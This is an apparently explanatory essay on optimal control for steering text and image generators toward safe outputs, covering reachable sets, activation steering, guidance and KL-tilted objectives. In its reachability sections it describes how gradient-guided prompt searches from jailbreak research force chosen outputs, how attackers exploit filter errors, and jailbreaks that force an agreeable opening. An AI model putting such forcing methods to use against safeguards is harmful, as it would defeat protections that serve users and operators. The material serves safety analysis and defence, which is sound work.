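# Steering text and image generation step by step with optimal control

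## How generation becomes a control problem

Text and image generators build their output in steps. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, extends a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture through many small corrections. A second program can therefore measure the half-finished result and alter what comes next. Engineers already study this kind of problem in control theory, which deals with systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and chemical plants, and with the controllers that measure and adjust them while they run. Optimal control is the branch that chooses the adjustments by minimising a stated objective, typically some mix of distance from the target and effort spent.

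A controller is attractive for safety because it can work on a trained model without retraining it. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue that retraining alone could never be enough, because safe behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list all of those in advance. This is somewhat overstated, since models respond sensibly to many situations that nobody listed. Still, a controller can check each answer as the model generates it, after training has ended. Its designer has to decide where in the generation to intervene for safety, and how strongly.

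### One token and one denoising step

A language model starts each step with the prefix, which is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. From the prefix, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The model then draws the next token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prefix, and repeats the process.

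Suppose the prefix is "To clean the sink, mix the vinegar with" and only three continuations matter: "water" with logit 2, "soda" with logit 1 and "bleach" with logit 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About one run in eleven therefore recommends a mixture that gives off chlorine gas, and "bleach" then becomes part of the prefix and influences every later token. Most systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches one.

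A denoising step changes the whole image slightly, whereas a token step adds one token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. *Back to Basics* (2025) gives a version of the denoising step in three lines of code. Let $z$ be the current noisy image and let $t$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network estimates the clean image $\hat{x}$ from $z$ and $t$. The sampler then computes the velocity that would carry $z$ to $\hat{x}$ by $t = 1$, $v = (\hat{x} - z)/(1 - t)$, and moves $z$ a short way at that velocity.

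If a pixel has brightness 0.2 at $t = 0.5$ and the network estimates its clean value as 0.8, the velocity is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and a step to $t = 0.6$ moves the pixel to 0.32. Five such steps would bring the pixel to exactly 0.8 if the estimate never changed. In practice it changes because the network makes a new estimate from a cleaner input at each step, and a controller can use these changes to steer generation.

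Some samplers add fresh noise at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how an older sampler, DDPM, estimates the clean image at each step, then draws a slightly less noisy image at random, centred on a value that the estimate determines. DDPM typically needs 1,000 of these steps. Flow models, which are closely related, add no noise after the starting draw, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture.

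### The shared equation and where it came from

Both procedures fit one equation:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps, meaning everything about the generation so far that determines what can come next. The control input $u_k$ is the change a controller adds at that step, $f$ is the update that the network and sampler compute, and $w_k$ is random noise. The sequence of states is called the trajectory. If $u_k = 0$ at every step, the model runs as released.

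A controller also needs something to measure, because the full state is far too large to compare with a target. Call this the measured output, $y_k = h(x_k)$; a toxicity classifier's score for the text so far would do. And an optimal controller needs a cost. A simple one, for a generation of $K$ steps, is

$$J = y_K^2 + r\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \|u_k\|^2$$

where $y_K$ is the harm score of the finished output and the number $r$ sets the price of intervening. A large $r$ makes for a timid controller, and a small one for a controller that will distort the output to bring the score down.

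The plus sign in the equation is literal for diffusion, where the sampler adds noise to an array of numbers, but nobody can add a random number to a sentence. In *Taming AI Bots* (May 2023), one of the two papers that brought this framing to language models, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues therefore defined the state using the logits, which are ordinary numbers, and treated the random draw as a disturbance added to them. They asked whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. Their system had two inputs, one for the user, who may be hostile, and one for a safeguard built in by the designer. The safeguard was meant to alter the conversation as little as possible while maximizing the number of turns an attacker would need to reach toxic output. They also proposed acting well before the conversation reached that point, using simulated continuations to estimate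 the danger. They expected no tractable solution for real chatbots without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Much of the later work makes such assumptions, and its value depends on how well they hold.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), published later the same year, defines the control system directly on tokens. The state is any sequence of tokens. At each step, the controller either adds a token to the sequence or gives no input, in which case the model samples one itself. The measured output is the latest few tokens. Unlike an aircraft's state, this state grows at every step and jumps from one sequence to another. The controller and the model also take turns adding tokens, whereas a pilot's input and the laws of flight act on an aircraft at the same time. The paper drops the earlier paper's restriction to sentences a person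 might plausibly have written, which was the right choice for safety work because attackers can use implausible ones. Its main results concern reachable sets, meaning the outputs that a prompt can force.

### Three clocks

Papers in this field index their equations by "time", which can mean three different things. On the token clock, each step adds a token. On the denoising clock, each step removes a little noise from the image. On the layer clock, each step is one layer of the network, which takes in a list of numbers for every token (the activations) and passes altered lists to the next layer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) puts the usual depth of a language model at between 6 and about 100 layers.

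The layer clock runs through every layer during each tick of the other two clocks. A 32-layer model that writes a 200-token answer goes through 200 ticks of the token clock and 6,400 of the layer clock. An image generator with 24 layers and 50 denoising steps goes through 1,200 layer updates per image.

Much of the recent control work on language models treats layers as time steps. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, take the textbook continuous-time equation of a feedback controller and replace time with the layer number. They note that earlier control-theoretic studies had mostly worked at the level of tokens. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write the step from one layer to the next as $z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k$, where $z_k$ holds the activations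 of the last token, $\phi_k$ is the layer and $u_k$ is a vector that the controller adds. Their plan covers a single pass through the layers and starts again for each new token. An error bound for such a plan therefore applies only to how far the activations can stray within one pass, and does not guarantee that a 200-token answer won't drift.

| | Token clock | Denoising clock | Layer clock |
|---|---|---|---|
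| State | The prefix | The noisy image | The activations after a layer |
| Update | Compute probabilities, append a token | Estimate the clean image, move part of the way | Apply the next layer |
| Noise | The random draw of the token | Fresh noise, or none in flow models | None |
| Typical input | A shift in the logits | A vector added to the update | A vector added to the activations |
| Measured output | A harm score for the text so far | A harm score for the estimated clean image | Strength of a feature, such as toxicity, in the activations |
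| Cost | Harm in the finished text, plus size of the shifts | Harm in the finished image, plus size of the added vectors | Distance from the desired feature strength, plus size of the added vectors |

The vocabulary is not settled. Farid also writes of "three clocks", but these are layers, tokens and training. Training sets the network's weights, which stay frozen during generation, so it is not a clock here. Amo Alonso and Pavone count four axes. Their "generation axis" covers both token writing and denoising, their "token axis" refers to positions within the text being processed, and a fourth axis counts the turns of a conversation. The direction of counting also varies within denoising. DDPM numbers its noise levels down to zero at the clean image, while *Back to Basics* counts up to 1. *Z-Cache* (2026), a paper on speeding up image generation, uses a separate index for the order of the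 steps only to avoid this confusion. "Intervene early" can therefore mean in the first few tokens, at high noise, or in the shallow layers.

### Open and closed loop

A heater on a timer is an open-loop system. It runs for twenty minutes of every hour, whatever the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature and switching the heater on when the reading falls below the setpoint, the temperature the owner has chosen. The two may keep the room equally warm on an ordinary day, but if someone opens a window, only the thermostat runs the heater for longer. Feedback control depends on what its sensor measures, so a thermostat next to a lamp will keep that corner at the right temperature while the rest of the room goes cold.

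The difference shows up in numbers in a toy system small enough to work through by hand:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k, \qquad x_0 = 1$$

Here $x_k$ is a risk score for the text or image after $k$ steps. Without intervention, the score grows by a fifth at every step, from 1 to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and, after four steps, 2.07. The factor 1.2 is chosen for easy arithmetic and describes no particular model, but errors can compound in a similar way in practice. A language model spends most of its training predicting each token from correct text, but in use it continues from its own output. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe how a small early error can then lead the model to inputs that its training never covered, where further errors accumulate.

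If a designer only wants to stop the growth, an open-loop controller can subtract 0.2 at every step, which keeps the score at 1 when $x_0 = 1$. But if the true starting score is 1.1, the same inputs give 1.12, 1.14, 1.17 and 1.21. The initial error of 0.1 doubles in four steps and keeps growing. A closed-loop rule that subtracts a fifth of the *measured* score, $u_k = -0.2\,x_k$, holds the score at 1.1. This stops the error from growing, though lowering the score would take stronger feedback. The rule also depends on accurate measurement. If the sensor reads half the true score, the rule subtracts half as much as it should, and the score grows by a tenth at every step.

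### Prompts, token reweighting, activation steering and guidance

The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of steering a language model into prompts, changes to activations and edits to the model's weights. Weight edits change $f$ itself, while the other two act through the input and leave $f$ unchanged.

A prompt influences generation through the state. A standing instruction that an operator places before every conversation, such as "be polite and refuse dangerous requests", is open-loop control because its wording doesn't depend on what the model writes. A user who reads the answer and rephrases the question is applying closed-loop control by hand, as is an attacker who keeps adjusting a request until the model complies.

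Token reweighting adjusts the logits before a token is drawn. In the vinegar example, subtracting 2 from the logit of "bleach" cuts its probability from 0.09 to 0.01, and the probability it loses goes to "water" and "soda". If the subtraction is applied to every prompt, it is open loop, and it will also make "bleach" less likely when someone asks how to whiten a shirt. It becomes closed loop if it is applied only when a classifier flags the prefix as being about mixing chemicals. This requires an extra classifier call at each token, and the subtraction will be misapplied whenever the classifier is wrong.

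Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network, usually by adding a vector. In the common method, which Nguyen and colleagues review, the model is run on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and the difference between their average activations at a layer gives the direction to push. Activation Addition adds a fixed multiple of that vector to every prompt, which makes it open loop. Directional Ablation measures how far the current activations point along the direction and removes that component, so its control input depends on the state. Nguyen and colleagues describe their own controller as closed loop, but Skifstad and colleagues object that it computes its signals offline, which makes it open loop in effect. Skifstad and colleagues have the stronger case, because the controller's feedback uses averages over training prompts, and the resulting vectors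 are fixed before any user's prompt arrives.

Guidance is the corresponding tool for diffusion and flow models. At each denoising step, it adds a term that pushes the image towards a higher expected reward, such as a score for matching the caption or for containing nothing violent. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) treats the two most widely used forms, classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance, as special cases of this scheme. Guidance is closed loop because the push depends on the current noisy image, although the user normally sets its overall strength beforehand.

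That strength is hard to set well. As it rises, the images score better on the reward but look less like the training data, until they become unrealistic or degenerate. Dandapanthula and Boffi attribute part of this problem to the way practical samplers estimate the expected reward from very few simulated endings, often because simulating more would take too much computation. Using so few can make the guidance much stronger than the user intended. They calculate the effect exactly for a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. At one moderate setting, exact guidance would cut the variance of the samples to 33% of its original value, while guidance based on a single simulated ending cuts it to 14%.

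## Checking that the desired output can be reached

A controller can only reach outputs that its permitted inputs can produce. If the desired output is not among them, a better objective or feedback rule won't help. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore treat what is attainable as a more basic question than how to intervene.

The toy risk score from the previous section, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, shows how a limit on the input can determine whether a target is reachable. Suppose the controller can add or subtract at most 0.1 at each step. From a starting score of 1, subtracting the full amount every time gives 1.1, 1.22, 1.36 and 1.54, while adding it every time gives 2.61 after four steps. Every value between 1.54 and 2.61 is also attainable at the fourth step because the inputs can vary smoothly. No rule for choosing the inputs can reach a target below 1 from this starting score. From a starting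 score of 0.5, four steps with the same input limit can reach any score from 0.50 to 1.57, which includes part of the target.

These intervals are reachable sets. For a start $x_0$ and $t$ steps,

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, t) = \{\, y : \text{some permitted inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

A system is controllable on a target set if every start under consideration can reach all of that set. After four steps, the only values reachable from both starts above are those from 1.54 to 1.57, so the toy system is controllable only within that range.

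Randomness complicates the definition for language models. The softmax gives every token some probability, so at any temperature above zero a model can produce any text, however unlikely. Soatto and colleagues therefore set a threshold, calling a sentence reachable at level $\theta$ if the model produces it with probability of at least $\theta$. They call a model controllable if, for every sentence that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet, some starting input leads to it with probability close to one within a fixed number of steps.

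For safety, the threshold should depend on whether the output is safe or harmful. An operator wants a safe answer with near certainty, but a harmful answer that appears on average once in a thousand attempts is already a problem, because an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

Soatto and colleagues also prove conditions for controlling the most recent tokens of a conversation. One necessary condition is that the model can still produce every possible next output when only the earlier part of the context varies and the latest part is fixed. Their argument that real chatbots are controllable, however, relies on the postulate that a well-trained model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively invertible. They call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say the experiments needed to test it are infeasible.

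### What short prompts can force

Bhargava and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most likely token. In 2023 they tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages from Wikipedia. For each passage they chose a target token and searched for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the model output the target next. They built prompts of up to three tokens greedily. For prompts of four to ten tokens they used greedy coordinate gradient, a method from research on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) that uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap.

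The easiest target was the token that came next in the original article, which the models had learned to predict. Across 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, a prompt of at most ten tokens could force the model to produce it more than 97% of the time. Another test used 25 passages and targeted each of the 75 tokens that the model ranked as most likely. Prompts could produce at least 85% of them. The hardest test drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, down to the least likely token in the vocabulary, and Falcon-7b produced the target in 46% of cases. In those cases, the length of prompt needed had little to do with how unlikely the token had been, and four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

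An improbable output may therefore still be reachable. A safety case based on how rarely a model produces something in ordinary use does not cover users who can choose any prompt. The experiment tested single tokens on models that are now old, and forcing one odd word is much easier than forcing a page of instructions. But the search gives only a lower bound on what is reachable, because some of the 54% of targets it missed may have prompts that it failed to find.

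To bound the reachable set from above, Bhargava and colleagues analysed a single attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. The controller chooses $k$ of the tokens and the rest are imposed. Let $Y^*$ be the layer's desired output for the imposed tokens. Run the layer on the imposed tokens alone, and let $d_i$ be the size of the part of token $i$'s output that lies at right angles to $Y^*$. The desired output can be reached only if

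$$d_i \le k\,\gamma_i \ \text{ for every imposed token } i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{a}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}$$

Here $M_u$ is the maximum length allowed for a control token's vector, and $\sigma_v$ is the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. $g_i$ is the total weight, before normalisation, that token $i$ gives to the imposed tokens, and $a$ grows with the lengths of the control and imposed vectors. The imposed tokens move the output away from the target, and the control tokens have to cancel that effect. If $d_i = 3$ and $\gamma_i = 0.5$, five control tokens are too few, but six might be enough.

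The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an output that meets it may still be unreachable. It also applies to only one layer, but a real model has dozens of layers and adds each layer's input back to its output, so the controller can reach outputs that the one-layer condition rules out.

### Estimating the controllable set by sampling

No formula gives the reachable set of a whole commercial model, but a tester can estimate it by running the model many times and recording the outputs. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method for doing this, with open-source software and bounds on the number of runs required. The method treats the model as a black box and assumes only that the measured output has a limited range.

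The method models a conversation as a "dialogue process" in which each step is a full turn. The process starts from an opening prompt $x_0$. At each turn the user supplies an input $u$, and the model produces a new text or image $x_t$ that may depend on everything before it. The measured output $y_t$ might be a character count or a formality score between 0 and 1. The inputs can be of any kind, including activation steering, but the experiments use prompts.

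Earlier sampling methods from control engineering return a continuous region, such as the smallest box around the observed values. This works badly for a model with a finite vocabulary, which can produce only a countable set of texts. Its scores are separate points even on a continuous scale, and a box would include the gaps between them. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the scale into $N$ bins and ignore any bin that the runs hit with a probability below a chosen cutoff $p$. With a tolerance of $\gamma = 0.1$ (unrelated to the $\gamma_i$ above), a formality score from 0 to 1 needs ten bins.

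The first bound gives the number of runs $m$ needed from a single start:

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

If a run lands in a given bin with probability at least $p$, then $m$ independent runs all miss that bin with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the probability of missing at least one of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this bound equal to the permitted error $\delta_R$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula. With 10 bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta_R = 0.001$, 180 runs are enough.

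A second bound covers the choice of starts. Demanding that literally every opening prompt can reach a bin is too strict, because a single perverse prompt would rule the bin out. The method instead aims for the $\alpha$-controllable set, which contains the bins reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starts. It samples $k$ starts, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all $k$ estimates. The required number is

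$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the total weight of wrongly included bins, each weighted by the share of starts that reach it, and $\delta_C$ is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the tester needs 57 starts. A bin that falls short of the 90% requirement would survive 57 such comparisons with a probability below $0.9^{57}$, or about 0.25%.

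The whole test then takes $57 \times 180 = 10{,}260$ runs. Its overall confidence is $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.999^{57}$, or about 90%. If each run is a five-turn conversation, the model must generate 51,300 replies, which is feasible for a small model and short answers.

Cheng and colleagues checked the first bound on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google. They approximated the true distribution of its formality scores with 10,000 replies and repeated the estimate 200 times. The formula gave 104 runs for 95% confidence, but about 40 were enough in practice.

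The second bound needs more care, because the estimate can leave out bins that belong in the set and include bins that don't. It is certain to include every bin that belongs only when $\alpha = 0$, although Cheng and colleagues state in a footnote that it never leaves one out. When $\alpha = 0.1$, a bin reachable from 95% of starts belongs in the set, yet it has only about a 5% chance of appearing in all 57 estimates. A missing bin is therefore weak evidence that fewer than 90% of starts can reach it. The proof also assumes that each start's estimate is exact, but 180 runs will almost certainly pick up a bin with a probability of 4%, which is just below the cutoff.

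In their later account of the method, Amo Alonso and Pavone keep any bin that appears for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the sampled starts. This fits the definition better, but they still use the old formula for $k$, which was derived for bins that appear every time. The new rule would often wrongly keep a bin reachable from 89% of starts.

### Formality, word length and images

In the main experiment, three small language models had to write a story with a given level of formality, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each attempt. If the score was off, the next message stated whether the attempt was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured values. The conversation could run for up to five turns, and another language model wrote the openings.

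Without examples in the first message, none of the three models was controllable over the full range of formality after five turns, and all of them tended to produce formal text. Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range. When the first message included five sample sentences with their formality levels, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B reached more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns of corrections without them, whereas SmolLM3-3B reached more after the five turns of corrections.

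The corrections often failed to bring the score to the requested value. Trajectories overshot, even though each message included the size of the error. In one conversation with Qwen3-4B, the request was for 96.31% formality and the first attempt scored 99.72%. Told that this was too formal, the model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. It then changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back to "at once". These revisions were far too small to correct the error. Correction worked better for a request of 25.65%, where one message moved the score from 12.27% to 25.24%.

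Results on other tasks did not follow from the results on formality, as the coverage with five examples shows:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Part of the range | Full range | Full range |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number, as requested | Not controllable on both | Controllable on both | Not controllable on both |

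Qwen3-4B was the most faithful model on formality and the worst on word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as asked, but not from enough of the openings to pass the test. A model can therefore do well on average even when control fails from some openings.

Across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality range. The match between requested and actual formality improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the largest version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. The paper is inconsistent about whether these conversations lasted five turns or one, so the figures are hard to compare with those for the three models above. The largest version tested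 is also much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

For images, Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best generator, FLUX-s, generally produced more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9 between requested and actual counts, but it was typically off by 3.5 objects. The test used a single empty start, so it measured reachability but not whether control survives a change of context. Controlling position was harder. When asked to put an object in a corner or in the centre, the generators tended to put it in the centre. Even FLUX-s, which could reach all five positions, often put the object in the wrong one.

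The results for colour saturation show a weakness in defining controllability by coverage. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the full range of saturation, so they counted as controllable by this measure. Yet the saturation of the image was almost unrelated to the percentage in the prompt, with a correlation below 0.1. The paper describes saturation as "not controllable" in its main text but calls these two models theoretically controllable in its appendix. Both descriptions are defensible, because some prompt leads to each level of saturation but a user has no practical way of knowing which. Coverage is therefore a minimum requirement, and a designer also needs the output to respond predictably to the input.

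### Safe outputs from every start, harmful outputs from none

Safety places two requirements on the reachable set. The operator's inputs must be able to reach a safe output from every starting point, including a conversation that an attacker has already manipulated, and the user's inputs must not be able to reach a harmful output. High controllability helps meet the first requirement but can make the second harder to meet, because a model that follows its instructions closely will also follow an attacker's.

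The first requirement is easy to meet in a crude way, because an operator can always produce a safe output by stopping the model and printing a fixed refusal. Bhargava and colleagues exclude this kind of override from their definition as trivial, which makes sense for studying prompts, but it is still useful in an emergency. It is harder to determine whether the operator can steer the model to an answer that is both safe and useful. Sampling works well for this, because one successful run proves that an output is reachable from that start. The weakness is that a result at $\alpha = 0.1$ allows one start in ten to fail, and an attacker would look for those starts.

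Sampling cannot establish the second requirement, because its guarantees hold only for the distribution of inputs the tester sampled from. Cheng and colleagues state in their limitations that the guarantees do not transfer to a new distribution. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that a certificate of this kind "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution", but the bounds are distribution-free only in the sense that the same formula applies whichever distribution the tester samples from.

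In the formality experiment, Gemma3-4B missed half of the range when the prompt had no examples, but reached that half once the prompt included five sample sentences. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the missed half as provably unreachable by any admissible input. The test without examples showed only that one style of prompt, with one template for corrections, rarely or never produced outputs in that half.

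An attacker's prompts can be much further from the tester's than that. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about $10^{48}$ different ten-token prompts. If exactly one of them produces a harmful answer, a tester who draws prompts uniformly at random will in practice never find it, but a search guided by gradients might. Lowering the cutoff $p$ helps only slightly. In Cheng and colleagues' example, with eight bins of toxicity, $p = 0.001$ and 95% confidence, their formula requires 5,073 runs (the paper gives 2,204). With just two bins, safe and unsafe, and a cutoff of one in a million, the test takes 3.7 million runs from each start and would still miss the single harmful prompt.

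Errors in measuring harm also affect the test. If the classifier fails to recognise dangerous answers, the unsafe bin stays empty however many runs the tester adds. Soatto and colleagues argue that a chatbot that monitors itself recognises toxic states less sharply if its training left out toxic text, and that an attacker needs no more turns to push it into such a state than if it had seen that text. Removing harmful material from training can therefore weaken a safeguard that relies on the model to detect harm.

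A proof that a model can't produce harmful output would have to cover all possible inputs, and for some kinds of input no such proof can exist. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, can produce any output vector if an attacker controls the input vectors directly. Each transformer block computes $g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, where LN rescales its input to a limited length and $f$ is continuous, so the length of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some constant $M$.

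For any target $y$, let $F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, which maps a ball of radius $M + \|y\|$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself has at least one point that it doesn't move. At that point $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, which rearranges to $g(x) = y$. So every target can be reached from some input, and the same holds for a stack of blocks. The $+\,x$ term is essential, since Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that attention without it can have unreachable outputs.

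The argument does not depend on what the network learned, so safety training cannot change the conclusion. It also applies to image generators that start from random noise and add none afterward. For any picture, however objectionable, some starting noise leads to it. To demonstrate the result on text, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2, released in 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

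Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorem does not apply directly to text prompts, the most common kind of input, because text can select only from a fixed list of input vectors. Operators who publish a model's weights or let users supply the starting noise are therefore exposed to a risk that operators who accept only text may not face. The theorem also does not show how to find the input that produces a given output. An attacker seeking harmful text would often need to know the passage already to aim for it, which removes much of the reason for the attack. Many jailbreaks avoid this problem by forcing only an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", after which the model supplies the rest.

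Jiang and Haghtalab take their result as further evidence that training needs to be backed by output filters. With a filter, users can receive only outputs that the model can produce and the filter lets through, so the reachable set that matters is that of the model and filter together. A filter that recognised and blocked every harmful output would make them all unreachable, whatever the model could produce. Real filters make mistakes, and an attacker can search for prompts that exploit them, just as Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts that forced the model to produce a particular token.

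## Stating what the controller should minimise

Even when safe outputs are reachable, the designer has to specify which of them the controller should prefer. Minimising harm alone is a poor objective, because a model that answers every question with a blank line would score perfectly. Most work in this field therefore penalises both the expected harm of the finished output and departures from the model's original behaviour.

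Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces a finished output $x$, let $q(x)$ be its probability under control, and let $c(x)$ be the harm cost. The standard objective is to minimise

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[c(x)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from $p$. The weight $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this difference is penalised. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Changing a 60/40 choice between two tokens to 48/52 gives a divergence of about 0.03, while changing it to 5/95 gives 0.70. If $q$ can produce something that $p$ never would, the divergence is infinite.

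Combining the two terms under one logarithm gives the solution:

$$J(q) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) - \beta\log Z, \qquad p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{-c(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at $q = p^*$. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising text, reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The literature calls $p^*$ a tilted distribution, because it shifts probability smoothly from high-cost outputs to low-cost ones. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, show that many apparently different ways of steering diffusion models are approximations to this one target.

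### The best next token

The tilted distribution covers whole outputs, but a language model chooses one token at a time. For a prefix $s$, define

$$h(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-c(x)/\beta} \mid s\right]$$

where the average is over all the endings that the original model might write. (The letter is standard, and this $h$ is unrelated to the measured-output function $h(x_k)$.) To find the tilted probability of a token $a$, add up $p^*$ over every text that begins with $s$ followed by $a$, then divide by the total for every text that begins with $s$. The result is

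$$p^*(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\,h(s,a)}{h(s)}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so $p^*(a) \propto p(a)h(a)$. The controller multiplies each token's probability by $h(a)$ and rescales. The value function $V(s) = -\beta\log h(s)$ is the lowest total cost obtainable from $s$, including the penalties for later steering.

Suppose a model chooses token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. Half of the endings after A are unsafe, compared with a tenth of those after B. An unsafe ending costs 1, a safe one costs nothing, and $\beta = 0.5$. An unsafe ending then has weight $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and a safe one has weight 1, so

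$$h(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.135 = 0.568, \qquad h(B) = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.135 = 0.914$$

Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.341 and 0.365, which rescale to 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. Tilting only this token lowers the share of unsafe endings from 34% to 29%, while tilting every later token as well lowers it to 6.5%. Most of the reduction comes from the later tokens, where tilting cuts unsafe endings from 50% to 12% after A and from 10% to 1.5% after B.

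*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a slightly different rule. Its value function is the plain expected reward when the original model finishes the text. In this example, the rule weights A by $e^{-0.5/0.5}$ and B by $e^{-0.1/0.5}$, which gives probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, a larger shift than under the previous rule. The table compares the two rules, and its last row assumes that one more token determines whether the ending is unsafe.

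| Controller | Probability of A | Unsafe endings | KL divergence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 34% | 0 | 0.340 |
| Tilts this token by $h$ | 0.48 | 29% | 0.028 | 0.307 |
| Tilts this token by expected harm | 0.40 | 26% | 0.079 | 0.301 |
| Tilts every token by $h$ | 0.48 | 6.5% | 0.218 | 0.174 |
| Tilts every token by expected harm | 0.40 | 5.7% | 0.247 | 0.180 |

Expected harm is the better guide when the controller can act only once, because it cannot correct a bad choice later. When the controller acts at every step, expected harm overstates the danger of A, since later steering will prevent most of the unsafe endings. The controller therefore steers harder than is optimal for its objective. The resulting error is small here but much larger in image guidance.

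Evaluating every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow, so *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the few tokens that the original model ranks highest. The controller therefore can't choose a safe token outside this shortlist, which is most likely to matter when an attacker's prompt has made all the top-ranked tokens harmful.

### The best push on a noisy image

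A diffusion model has no list of options to reweight, so the controller adds a push to each denoising step. In continuous time, the original sampler follows

$$dX_t = \mu_t(X_t)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the drift computed by the network and $\sigma_t\,dB_t$ is the fresh noise. As before, $t$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean image). The controller adds $\sigma_t u_t\,dt$. Over a short interval, this moves the centre of the noise distribution without changing its spread, which contributes $\tfrac12\|u_t\|^2 dt$ to the KL divergence. The objective therefore becomes

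$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\left[c(X_1) + \frac{\beta}{2}\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt\right]$$

For diffusion, then, penalising squared effort is the same as penalising departure from the original model.

Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the best input as follows, although they maximise a reward where the version here minimises a cost. Let $V_t(x)$ be the lowest cost still obtainable from image $x$ at time $t$. During a short interval $dt$, the controller pays $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|u\|^2dt$ and the image moves to a new point with its own value. The best $u$ makes the payment plus the expected new value as small as possible, and that minimum equals $V_t(x)$. Expanding to first order in $dt$ gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

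$$\partial_t V + \min_u\left\{(\mu + \sigma u)^\top\nabla V + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top\nabla^2 V) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|u\|^2\right\} = 0, \qquad V_1 = c$$

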